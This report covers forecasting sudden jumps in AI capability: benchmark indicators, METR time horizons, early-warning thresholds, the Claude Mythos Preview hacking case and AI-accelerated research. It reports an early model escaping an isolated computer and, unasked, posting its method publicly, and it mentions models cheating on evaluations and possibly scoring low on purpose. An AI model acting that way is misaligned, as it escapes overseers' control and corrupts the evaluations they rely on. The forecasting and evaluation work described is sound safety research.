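Scaling laws forecast what happens if developers scale up existing methods, so a new training method can suddenly make them wrong. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded at each level of training computation, then checked whether that limit held for models released in the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept raising the limit without more training computation. The researchers warn that a new kind of training recipe or model design could also raise the limit on other tasks.

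Reasoning models are the clearest recent case. Epoch AI links the acceleration it found to their arrival, but within a few months developers relied more on reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results), had models write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation per answer. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes. The one measure without an acceleration, a programming test called WeirdML, gives models five attempts and no outside tools. That may be why it did not detect the acceleration, although it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

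Small experiments can make a valuable method look worthless. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only above about 10²³ FLOPs. Once the method was known, Ruan and colleagues could predict from weaker models how much it would help stronger ones. Forecasters can therefore estimate how well a known method will work at a larger scale, but they have no comparable way to predict when someone will invent the next one.

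Better tools can also cause a jump without further training the model. Suppose a model performs each step of the 50-step task with 95% reliability, and someone adds software that catches and repairs half its mistakes. The effective reliability per step rises to 97.5%, and the success rate on the whole task rises from 8% to 28%.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) estimated how much such improvements could matter. It predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with basic tools and prompts, and 87% with better ones. Its central forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with the better tools and January 2028 without them. On a hacking benchmark, it predicted a smaller gap for January 2026, 55% against 66%. The forecast did not account for the possibility that models might use much more computation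 when answering.

Using that computation for repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts and the user can tell which one worked, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can often tell whether an attempt worked. In practice, attempts are less independent, and extra attempts don't help with a task the model always fails.

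Attackers may be willing to pay for more attempts than evaluators. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run of the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking on a simulated network costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 50 attempts would cost $150,000 to $250,000. If each attempt had about a 5% chance of success, an evaluator who could afford only five would have a 77% chance of seeing none succeed. A forecast of what a model can do should therefore state which tools and how many attempts it assumes, and evaluators need to repeat their tests when either changes, even if the model doesn't.

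## Choosing indicators of an approaching jump

No single measurement can forecast every kind of jump, so a warning system has to watch several. One way to find them is to follow the chain of events that leads to harm. A developer buys computing power, trains a model, tests it, lets staff use it and releases it, and then customers and criminals find out what it can do. An indicator from early in this chain gives more notice but reveals little about which ability is coming, and by the time a later one shows this, hardly any time is left to respond.

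The timings in the table are rough, because few people have tried to measure them.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it could move | How often it updates | Who can see it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and training computation | Resources for future models | Months to years before release | Quarterly accounts, occasional estimates | Partly public | Misses jumps that come from better methods |
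| Results from partly trained models | Ability during training | Weeks to months before the model is finished | As often as the developer tests | Developer | Later training can change the result |
| Tests with an early alarm | Progress towards one dangerous ability | Depends on the gap between alarm and danger | Each major model | Developer and invited evaluators | Covers only abilities someone thought to test |
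| AI's share in AI research | How much of the research AI does | Perhaps months before progress speeds up | Monthly or quarterly, if anyone keeps records | Developer | Can rise without faster progress |
| Internal use | What staff trust models to do | Often before release | Daily, from usage logs | Developer | The ability already exists by then |
| Capabilities index | General ability | At release or soon after | Each new model | Public | Hides small jumps and single skills |
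| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | At release or weeks later | Selected models | Public | Runs out of long tasks |
| Expert forecasts | Opinion about future progress | Years ahead | Surveys every year or more, individuals at any time | Public | Wide ranges and large revisions |
| Revenue, incidents and software flaws | Effects in the world | After people start using the model | Daily to quarterly | Mostly public | Late, with many other causes |

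Developers need chips before they can train a larger model, so chip orders are one of the earliest signs of an approaching jump. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues count trends in computing power among the inputs that have real predictive value. They also include investment, because investors have their own money at stake. But a chip order doesn't show whether the developer will use the chips to train a new model or to serve customers. A new method can also raise ability without extra computation, as Zhang and colleagues found for difficult mathematics.

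Tests on a partly trained model are more specific. A developer that tests a model one month into a three-month training run could have two months' notice before the model is finished. Patel, Snell and their colleagues designed their forecasting methods for this kind of test, but the methods work best if the developer keeps the same training recipe until the end.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The metrics include how researchers divide their time, how much a company spends on computing compared with staff, which important decisions it leaves to AI, and what its AI systems are allowed to do. Outsiders could estimate a few, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. For the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as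 industry-wide totals. They warn against relying on any one metric. For example, half of the new code at Google is AI-generated, but that doesn't mean research there goes twice as fast, because researchers also have to choose ideas, run experiments and interpret results.

Real-world effects are the last indicators to appear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. A count like this can confirm that an ability is in use, but it doesn't show who is benefiting, since defenders disclose flaws to fix them. Revenue is an even weaker sign because it also depends on prices and marketing.

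### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues described. The curve fixes only the distances between models, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The calculation is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. The calculation uses only benchmark results, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

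How much a point matters depends on the task. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 more to do the same on the programming test WeirdML.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models, according to Epoch AI. At the current rate, scores take about 11 months to rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. New records also come more often. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year from March 2023, whereas 13 reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every seven or eight weeks.

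Extended to 3 December 2026, the trend gives a score of 168.8 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. A model would therefore have to beat the trend by about six points, or more than five months of ordinary progress, before it clearly stood out. If the trend held and seven models a year set records, an alarm at the top of that interval would go off falsely about once every three years. That is a tolerable rate, but the alarm would miss any jump worth less than five months. (These figures use data from 1 September. Epoch AI introduced the Bayesian version on 4 November, so current scores may differ.)

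Scores have become less certain as record-setting models have moved beyond GPT-5. The uncertainty interval was 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This is partly because the intervals measure a model's position relative to the two fixed models, and Claude Fable 5 is well above both. The index also couldn't score a model that got nearly everything right until someone wrote harder tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

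Finding an acceleration is harder than finding a single outlier. Ho and colleagues look for one date on which the pace changed, but Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon also comes from an S-shaped curve, but the curve runs along task length instead of benchmark difficulty:

chance of success = σ(a − b × log₂(human time))

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the expression in brackets is zero, which gives a horizon of 2^(a/b). Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours.

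For each task, METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, then gives the model six attempts. According to METR, the thousand or so attempts should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and staff have to check whether the model cheated. METR also doesn't test every model. In May 2026 it had not published a figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

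In the latest figures, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed the new tasks because the old set had too few long ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 old tasks took people 16 hours or more. So METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In that range, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the result by hours.

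Replacing the tasks takes a lot of labor. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 27 hours each and paid three people to do every one, the work would take 4,050 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. In less than four months, METR would need tasks twice as long. METR has often estimated human times rather than measuring them. When METR (2026) enlarged the old set in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

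Changing the tasks can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the previous task set and 131 days on the January set, about a fifth shorter, although the models were largely the same. That difference is larger than the 10% ErnestScribbler found when varying the human times. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. The earlier example of a trigger, a doubling time under three months, is now close enough to the measured 3.6 months that another change of tasks could set it off. Whoever runs such a trigger should recalculate the old models' horizons on the new tasks before comparing results.

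The length of the time horizon varies between task sets far more than its doubling time does. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model's guesses of how long WeirdML tasks would take people. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's at the time, but gave GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. A claim that AI "can do 14-hour tasks" therefore means little unless readers know which tasks were used.

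How far either figure applies to ordinary work is disputed. Tasks with checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, so developers can improve models on them quickly. METR's November update also tested judgement, and the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

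Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, starts from an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, extrapolated from the capabilities index. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found for tasks inside the company and 177 times what Google found, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is weaker because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam also acknowledges objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

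Naam's argument is a good reason not to use the time horizon to forecast how soon AI will replace researchers. It matters less for a warning about hacking, because an attacker can usually check whether an attempt worked, much as METR's software can.

### Alarms below the danger level

Evaluators who test only for the dangerous ability will find out about it once it exists. They can get earlier notice by setting the alarm at a lower score, or on an easier task that a model would probably master first. They then have to decide how much lower to set it.

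Suppose experts judge that a model with a time horizon of 80 hours could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Each of the following could use up one doubling:

- The next test may be 3.6 months away.
- Protective measures may take another 3.6 months.
- Better prompts and tools may double the horizon of a model that has already passed its test.

If the developer allows for three doublings, the alarm is set at 10 hours. If it also allows for ErnestScribbler's possible measurement error, a factor of 2.3, the alarm drops to 4.3 hours. Public models are already far above both levels, so an alarm that allows for every uncertainty may go off too early for anyone to take it seriously.

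The margin also shrinks if progress accelerates. The first two doublings take 7.2 months at the present pace, but would take only 4.8 months if the horizon started doubling every 2.4 months. Developers should therefore lower the alarm threshold when progress speeds up.

The allowance for prompts and tools is the hardest to estimate. METR tries different tools on a small practice set before each main test, so its scores reflect reasonably good tools available at the time, but not tools that someone builds six months later. In the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified described earlier, better tools and prompts made a difference of 33 percentage points.

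Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI development, which Naam describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. The company meets the threshold if it has either observed the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. A rule like this allows for improvements that haven't happened yet, including better prompts and tools, without quantifying each one. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations.

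When a model is well below the danger level, evaluators can also give an all-clear that covers the next few models. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that both this model and further development along the same lines were unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. METR made this judgment conditional on trends continuing, which is sensible for ordinary progress. But a capability jump breaks the trend, so the all-clear would no longer apply when people most wanted to rely on it.

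### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of human-level AI attract the most attention, but nobody can score them yet because the dates haven't arrived. They have also changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For the full automation of labour, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between surveys. A warning system can use such surveys for little more than the direction of change.

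Short-range forecasts can be checked, and some have been too high and others too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

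METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. Another six weeks at the current pace would bring it to about 35 hours, still inside the January range. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks and the 27 hours applies only to public models. But it suggests Cotra may have overcorrected after one surprising result with a very wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

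In an earlier case, by contrast, some forecasters saw good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump, and GPT-5's horizon was under two and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, so the optimists' figure was more than three times too high for August but only about six months early.

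Two cases can't establish how accurate forecasters are in general, but they suggest that errors of several months are normal, which is as long as many protective measures would take to put in place. Forecasts are probably more useful as a record of what people expected than as warnings. If forecasters write down a range beforehand, everyone can see whether a new model is a surprise without arguing afterwards about what the trend was.

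### False readings

A saturated test can hide a jump. If the best model already scores 97%, a much better one can gain at most three points. Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of such leaks across widely used tests.

Developers can also train for the kind of task a test contains. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, mostly hacking exercises and machine-learning problems. OpenAI had openly aimed to improve its Codex models at both, and one or two extra successes would raise the time horizon noticeably. The result would overstate the model's general ability, but it could still be a valid warning about hacking, since a model trained on hacking exercises may have become better at hacking. Evaluators can limit the problem by keeping test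 questions private and replacing them often, which some benchmarks do every month.

Cheating inflates scores more directly. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Models may also score below their ability, by accident or strategically, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

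### Combining indicators

The most useful signs of a one-off break in the trend are results from partly trained models and tests that give early warning, and the developer has both. Outsiders will usually first see such a jump in the index or the time horizon, and only if it is large enough to stand out from the normal scatter.

Steady progress towards a known threshold is easier to monitor. Evaluators can use the trend in the index or time horizon to estimate when models will reach the threshold. They also need a test for the specific ability concerned, with an alarm set well below the dangerous level, because a model can be much better at one skill than other models with the same overall score.

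If progress itself speeds up, the share of research done by AI and the way staff use models may change first. The index and time horizon can then confirm the acceleration over several releases. Requiring both kinds of evidence before a full warning would reduce false alarms, while either kind alone could justify a watch. Agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and will rise together if developers improve their models mainly at coding.

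Targeted tests will not catch an ability that nobody thought to test for. To detect such an ability, a warning system has to rely on staff noticing something odd during internal use, or on incidents and unexplained rises in software flaws after release.

Outsiders therefore have early signs that are vague, such as chip orders, and clear signs that come late, such as index scores. Developers hold most of the indicators in between. Even when METR gained access to Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

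## Reconstructing one jump: Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. Few capability jumps are as well documented. Anthropic published the date its staff started using the model and the model's scores on the company's own index. Government testers and rival developers supplied most of the later dates.

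### The timeline

The dates up to 7 April come mainly from two Anthropic documents, *System Card* (2026) and *Project Glasswing* (2026). *System Card* is a safety report on the model, and *Project Glasswing* announces a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then |
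| Before 24 February | Early results in training suggest that Mythos will be very capable; Anthropic holds a 24-hour safety review |
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version |
| March | Anthropic tests the model's hacking ability; selected companies start using it |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on leaked documents about the model, and cybersecurity shares fall the next day |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its restricted release |
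| 16 April | Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 30 April | UK government testers report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has nearly matched Mythos in a simulated attack |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| August | The Chinese developer Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 but delays releasing its weights |
| 30 September | Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 can hack about as well as Mythos |

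Anthropic noticed the model's general strength before its hacking ability, which Anthropic had not specifically trained. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The paper covers about a month of testing, so Anthropic was probably studying the ability by early March. Engineers with no security training asked the model to look for a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning.

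Governments learned of the model before the public did. Anthropic gave government organisations access for testing before the announcement and had been discussing the model with US officials, although it didn't say when the testing or the discussions began. Most other people had no hint of the model until the leak.

### The size of the break

Anthropic measured the jump on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one line to the scores of its models before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores of those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The result depends heavily on the breakpoint, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving it one model later,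 to Opus 4.6, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

On the published chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos about 161. Anthropic made this gain of roughly eight points in 61 days. At the earlier rate, it would have taken six months.

If the faster period starts at Opus 4.6, Mythos is the only new model in it, so the slope depends on one score and one date. A straight line between the two models rises at 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. If the true gain was five points, the new rate would be 1.9 times the old one, and if it was 11, 4.2 times. Announcing the same model a month later would have reduced the increase to 2.0 times the old rate.

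An error of three points is realistic. Anthropic described the uncertainty in Mythos's score as quite large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. The company repeated the calculation without some groups of benchmarks and models, and checked whether earlier models had looked like breaks in the trend when they were new. The upward bend remained, but its size varied widely. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

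The evidence for a jump in hacking is stronger. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an *exploit*, a working way to use the flaw to break in. Opus 4.6 was good at the first step but nearly always failed at the second. It produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Mythos's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

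Outside tests support this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. That estimate relied partly on harder benchmarks that appeared after the announcement, so nobody could have made it in early April.

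### Competing explanations

Anthropic may have caught up with its rivals, which would make Mythos a large step for the company but an ordinary one for the industry. Naam converted Mythos's score to the public index and got about 161, close to the industry trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic had previously been behind on that index. One of Todd's readers pointed out that the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent check on them. It only shows how they compare with other developers' results.

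The mix of benchmarks may also have exaggerated the jump in general ability. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than the public one, and Mythos was especially good at those. Even so, the model's coding ability is what made it dangerous.

A third possibility is an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd suggested that it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic would have achieved future progress early, and later models would fall back towards the old trend. One outside guess is that its training used 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run growth but could have been a big step for Anthropic.

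Opus 4.7 scored back on the old trend nine days after the announcement, which is weak evidence that the jump was a one-off. Anthropic had already announced plans to test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos, so a lower score was unsurprising. Opus 4.7 also came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos's help with research.

Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, done without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It rejected the most consequential alternative, that AI had begun to speed up its own development, after interviewing the people responsible for the advances it could identify. Anthropic acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

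Anthropic also argued that any help from AI would have come from older models, so it would be little evidence about Mythos itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the older models had sped up research.

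Todd thought in the spring that the most plausible explanation was either a statistical fluke, which could include catching up, or a large training run. METR later favoured a sustained acceleration, based on an assessment that included unreleased models. Human research and a large training run could both have contributed to the jump, and neither rules out faster progress afterwards.

### What the indicators showed in January and February

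Some indicators had moved before Anthropic's staff got the model, but the public ones had moved very little.

| Indicator | What it showed before 24 February | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Early results from training Mythos | Very strong general ability | Anthropic |
| AISI's time horizon for hacking tasks | Faster progress than in November | UK government |
| Finding software flaws | Opus 4.6 was already good at it | Anthropic and some software developers |
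| Building exploits | Close to zero | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | On trend | Anthropic |
| METR's time horizon | On trend or slightly above | Public, once METR had tested Opus 4.6 |
| Training computation for Mythos | No reliable public estimate | Anthropic |

Outside the company, AISI had the clearest early sign of faster progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, known as their time horizon, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, but this figure stayed internal until AISI later published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even this faster trend. They then came close to perfect scores on AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their time horizons well.

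Testing exploit-building, the most relevant skill, would have given no warning because scores stayed near zero until Mythos. The ability to find flaws improved earlier. Anthropic had sent Firefox's developers 112 bug reports from Opus 4.6, all of which proved correct. An evaluator who treated reliable flaw-finding as a warning sign for exploit-building would have had at least 19 days' notice between the release of Opus 4.6 and the start of internal use of Mythos.

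This alarm is easy to choose in hindsight. It would not have indicated when the second skill would follow, and it could have gone off much earlier. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. The lead maintainer of curl, which is heavily checked software, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

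The early training results gave Anthropic reason to expect a strong model but did not show exactly how it would behave. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic later said it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and such behaviour occurred in those sessions.

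### Lead time at each arrival date

In the table, Anthropic's lead time for everything after internal use starts on 24 February, and the public's starts on 7 April. Counting from the leak would add 12 days to the public's lead time.

| Arrival | Date | Anthropic's lead time | Public's lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Probably by 24 February | Unknown | None |
| Staff use the model | 24 February | At least 1 day | None |
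| A rival releases a similar model | By 30 April | Up to 65 days | Up to 23 days |
| Anthropic releases the successor | 9 June | 105 days | 63 days |
| An open-weight model has similar ability | Perhaps by 30 September | Up to 218 days | Up to 176 days |

The 23-day figure applies to an ability somewhat below that of the finished Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had managed before. Epoch AI judged the newer version much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Even so, Axios was right that the defenders' head start was shrinking quickly, because Anthropic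 could not delay OpenAI's model by restricting its own.

The date for open models is harder to establish because it depends on the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that the model found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted one. But on AISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic models from the previous November and February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025.

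Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. British and US government testers evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

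Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for safety reasons. A researcher told Baptista and Chen that this appeared to be a first for a Chinese developer. By 30 September, however, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) was describing the model as open-weight. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its claim about the model's hacking abilities needs independent confirmation. The timing is plausible, though, because a gap of four to seven months from 7 April would end between August and November.

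### How defenders used the head start

Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted them to be able to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

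The partners found flaws quickly. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and other frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI cautions that some of this rise may be due to higher spending, since older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

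Fixing the flaws took much longer. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found. People first had to check the most serious reports by hand to avoid overwhelming the maintainers, many of whom were volunteers. In a sample of 198 reports, these reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The ratings were therefore fairly reliable, but people still had to review the reports and write the fixes.

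If the remaining reports were as reliable as the sample, Anthropic also had a backlog of more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of other serious ones. Carlini and colleagues warned that they might eventually have to relax the human checks.

Anthropic had promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. The successor models came out after 63 days, less than half that time.

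A fix helps only people who install it, and many systems stay unpatched for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. Mythos could turn known flaws into exploits as well as find new ones, so attackers with a similar model could target anyone slow to update.

Restricted access also excluded some defenders. IAPS warns that developers of open-source and critical infrastructure software may lack the money to fix flaws or access to models like Mythos. Anthropic expanded access to its strongest models for security professionals on 6 October, six months after the announcement.

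A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed later that month, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, read reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. But the reports also suggest that the teams had little spare capacity, even after six months of public warning.

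## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

In April 2026, Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains in Claude Mythos Preview. Seven months later, METR concluded that AI was probably causing most of the company's acceleration. If models now help build their successors, the next jump may come sooner than past progress suggests.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computation or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two:

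effective computation = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

To raise algorithmic efficiency, researchers think of ideas and run experiments to test them. They need labour, from people or AI, and computation for the experiments. Cotra's simple model gives both the same weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computation)

If AI makes researchers four times as productive but the company has no extra chips for experiments, algorithmic progress only doubles (√4 = 2), because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If computing power for experiments also quadruples, so does progress.

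Progress also slows because researchers find the easy improvements early. Suppose experiment computation stays fixed and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also produces AI that quadruples the research labour, research goes twice as fast, and the next doubling takes 75% as long. If the first doubling took 6 months, the next two would take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and any number of doublings would fit within two years, though in practice something else would limit progress before then. If each doubling of efficiency only doubles the labour, the next one takes 6% longer, and progress gradually slows.

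*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI itself. Whether this feedback loop leads to a sudden jump in capability depends on how the factor changes as models improve, so a factor of two today is compatible with either outcome.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so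 it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

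When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that share would mean AI assistance alone raised it to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.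 METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

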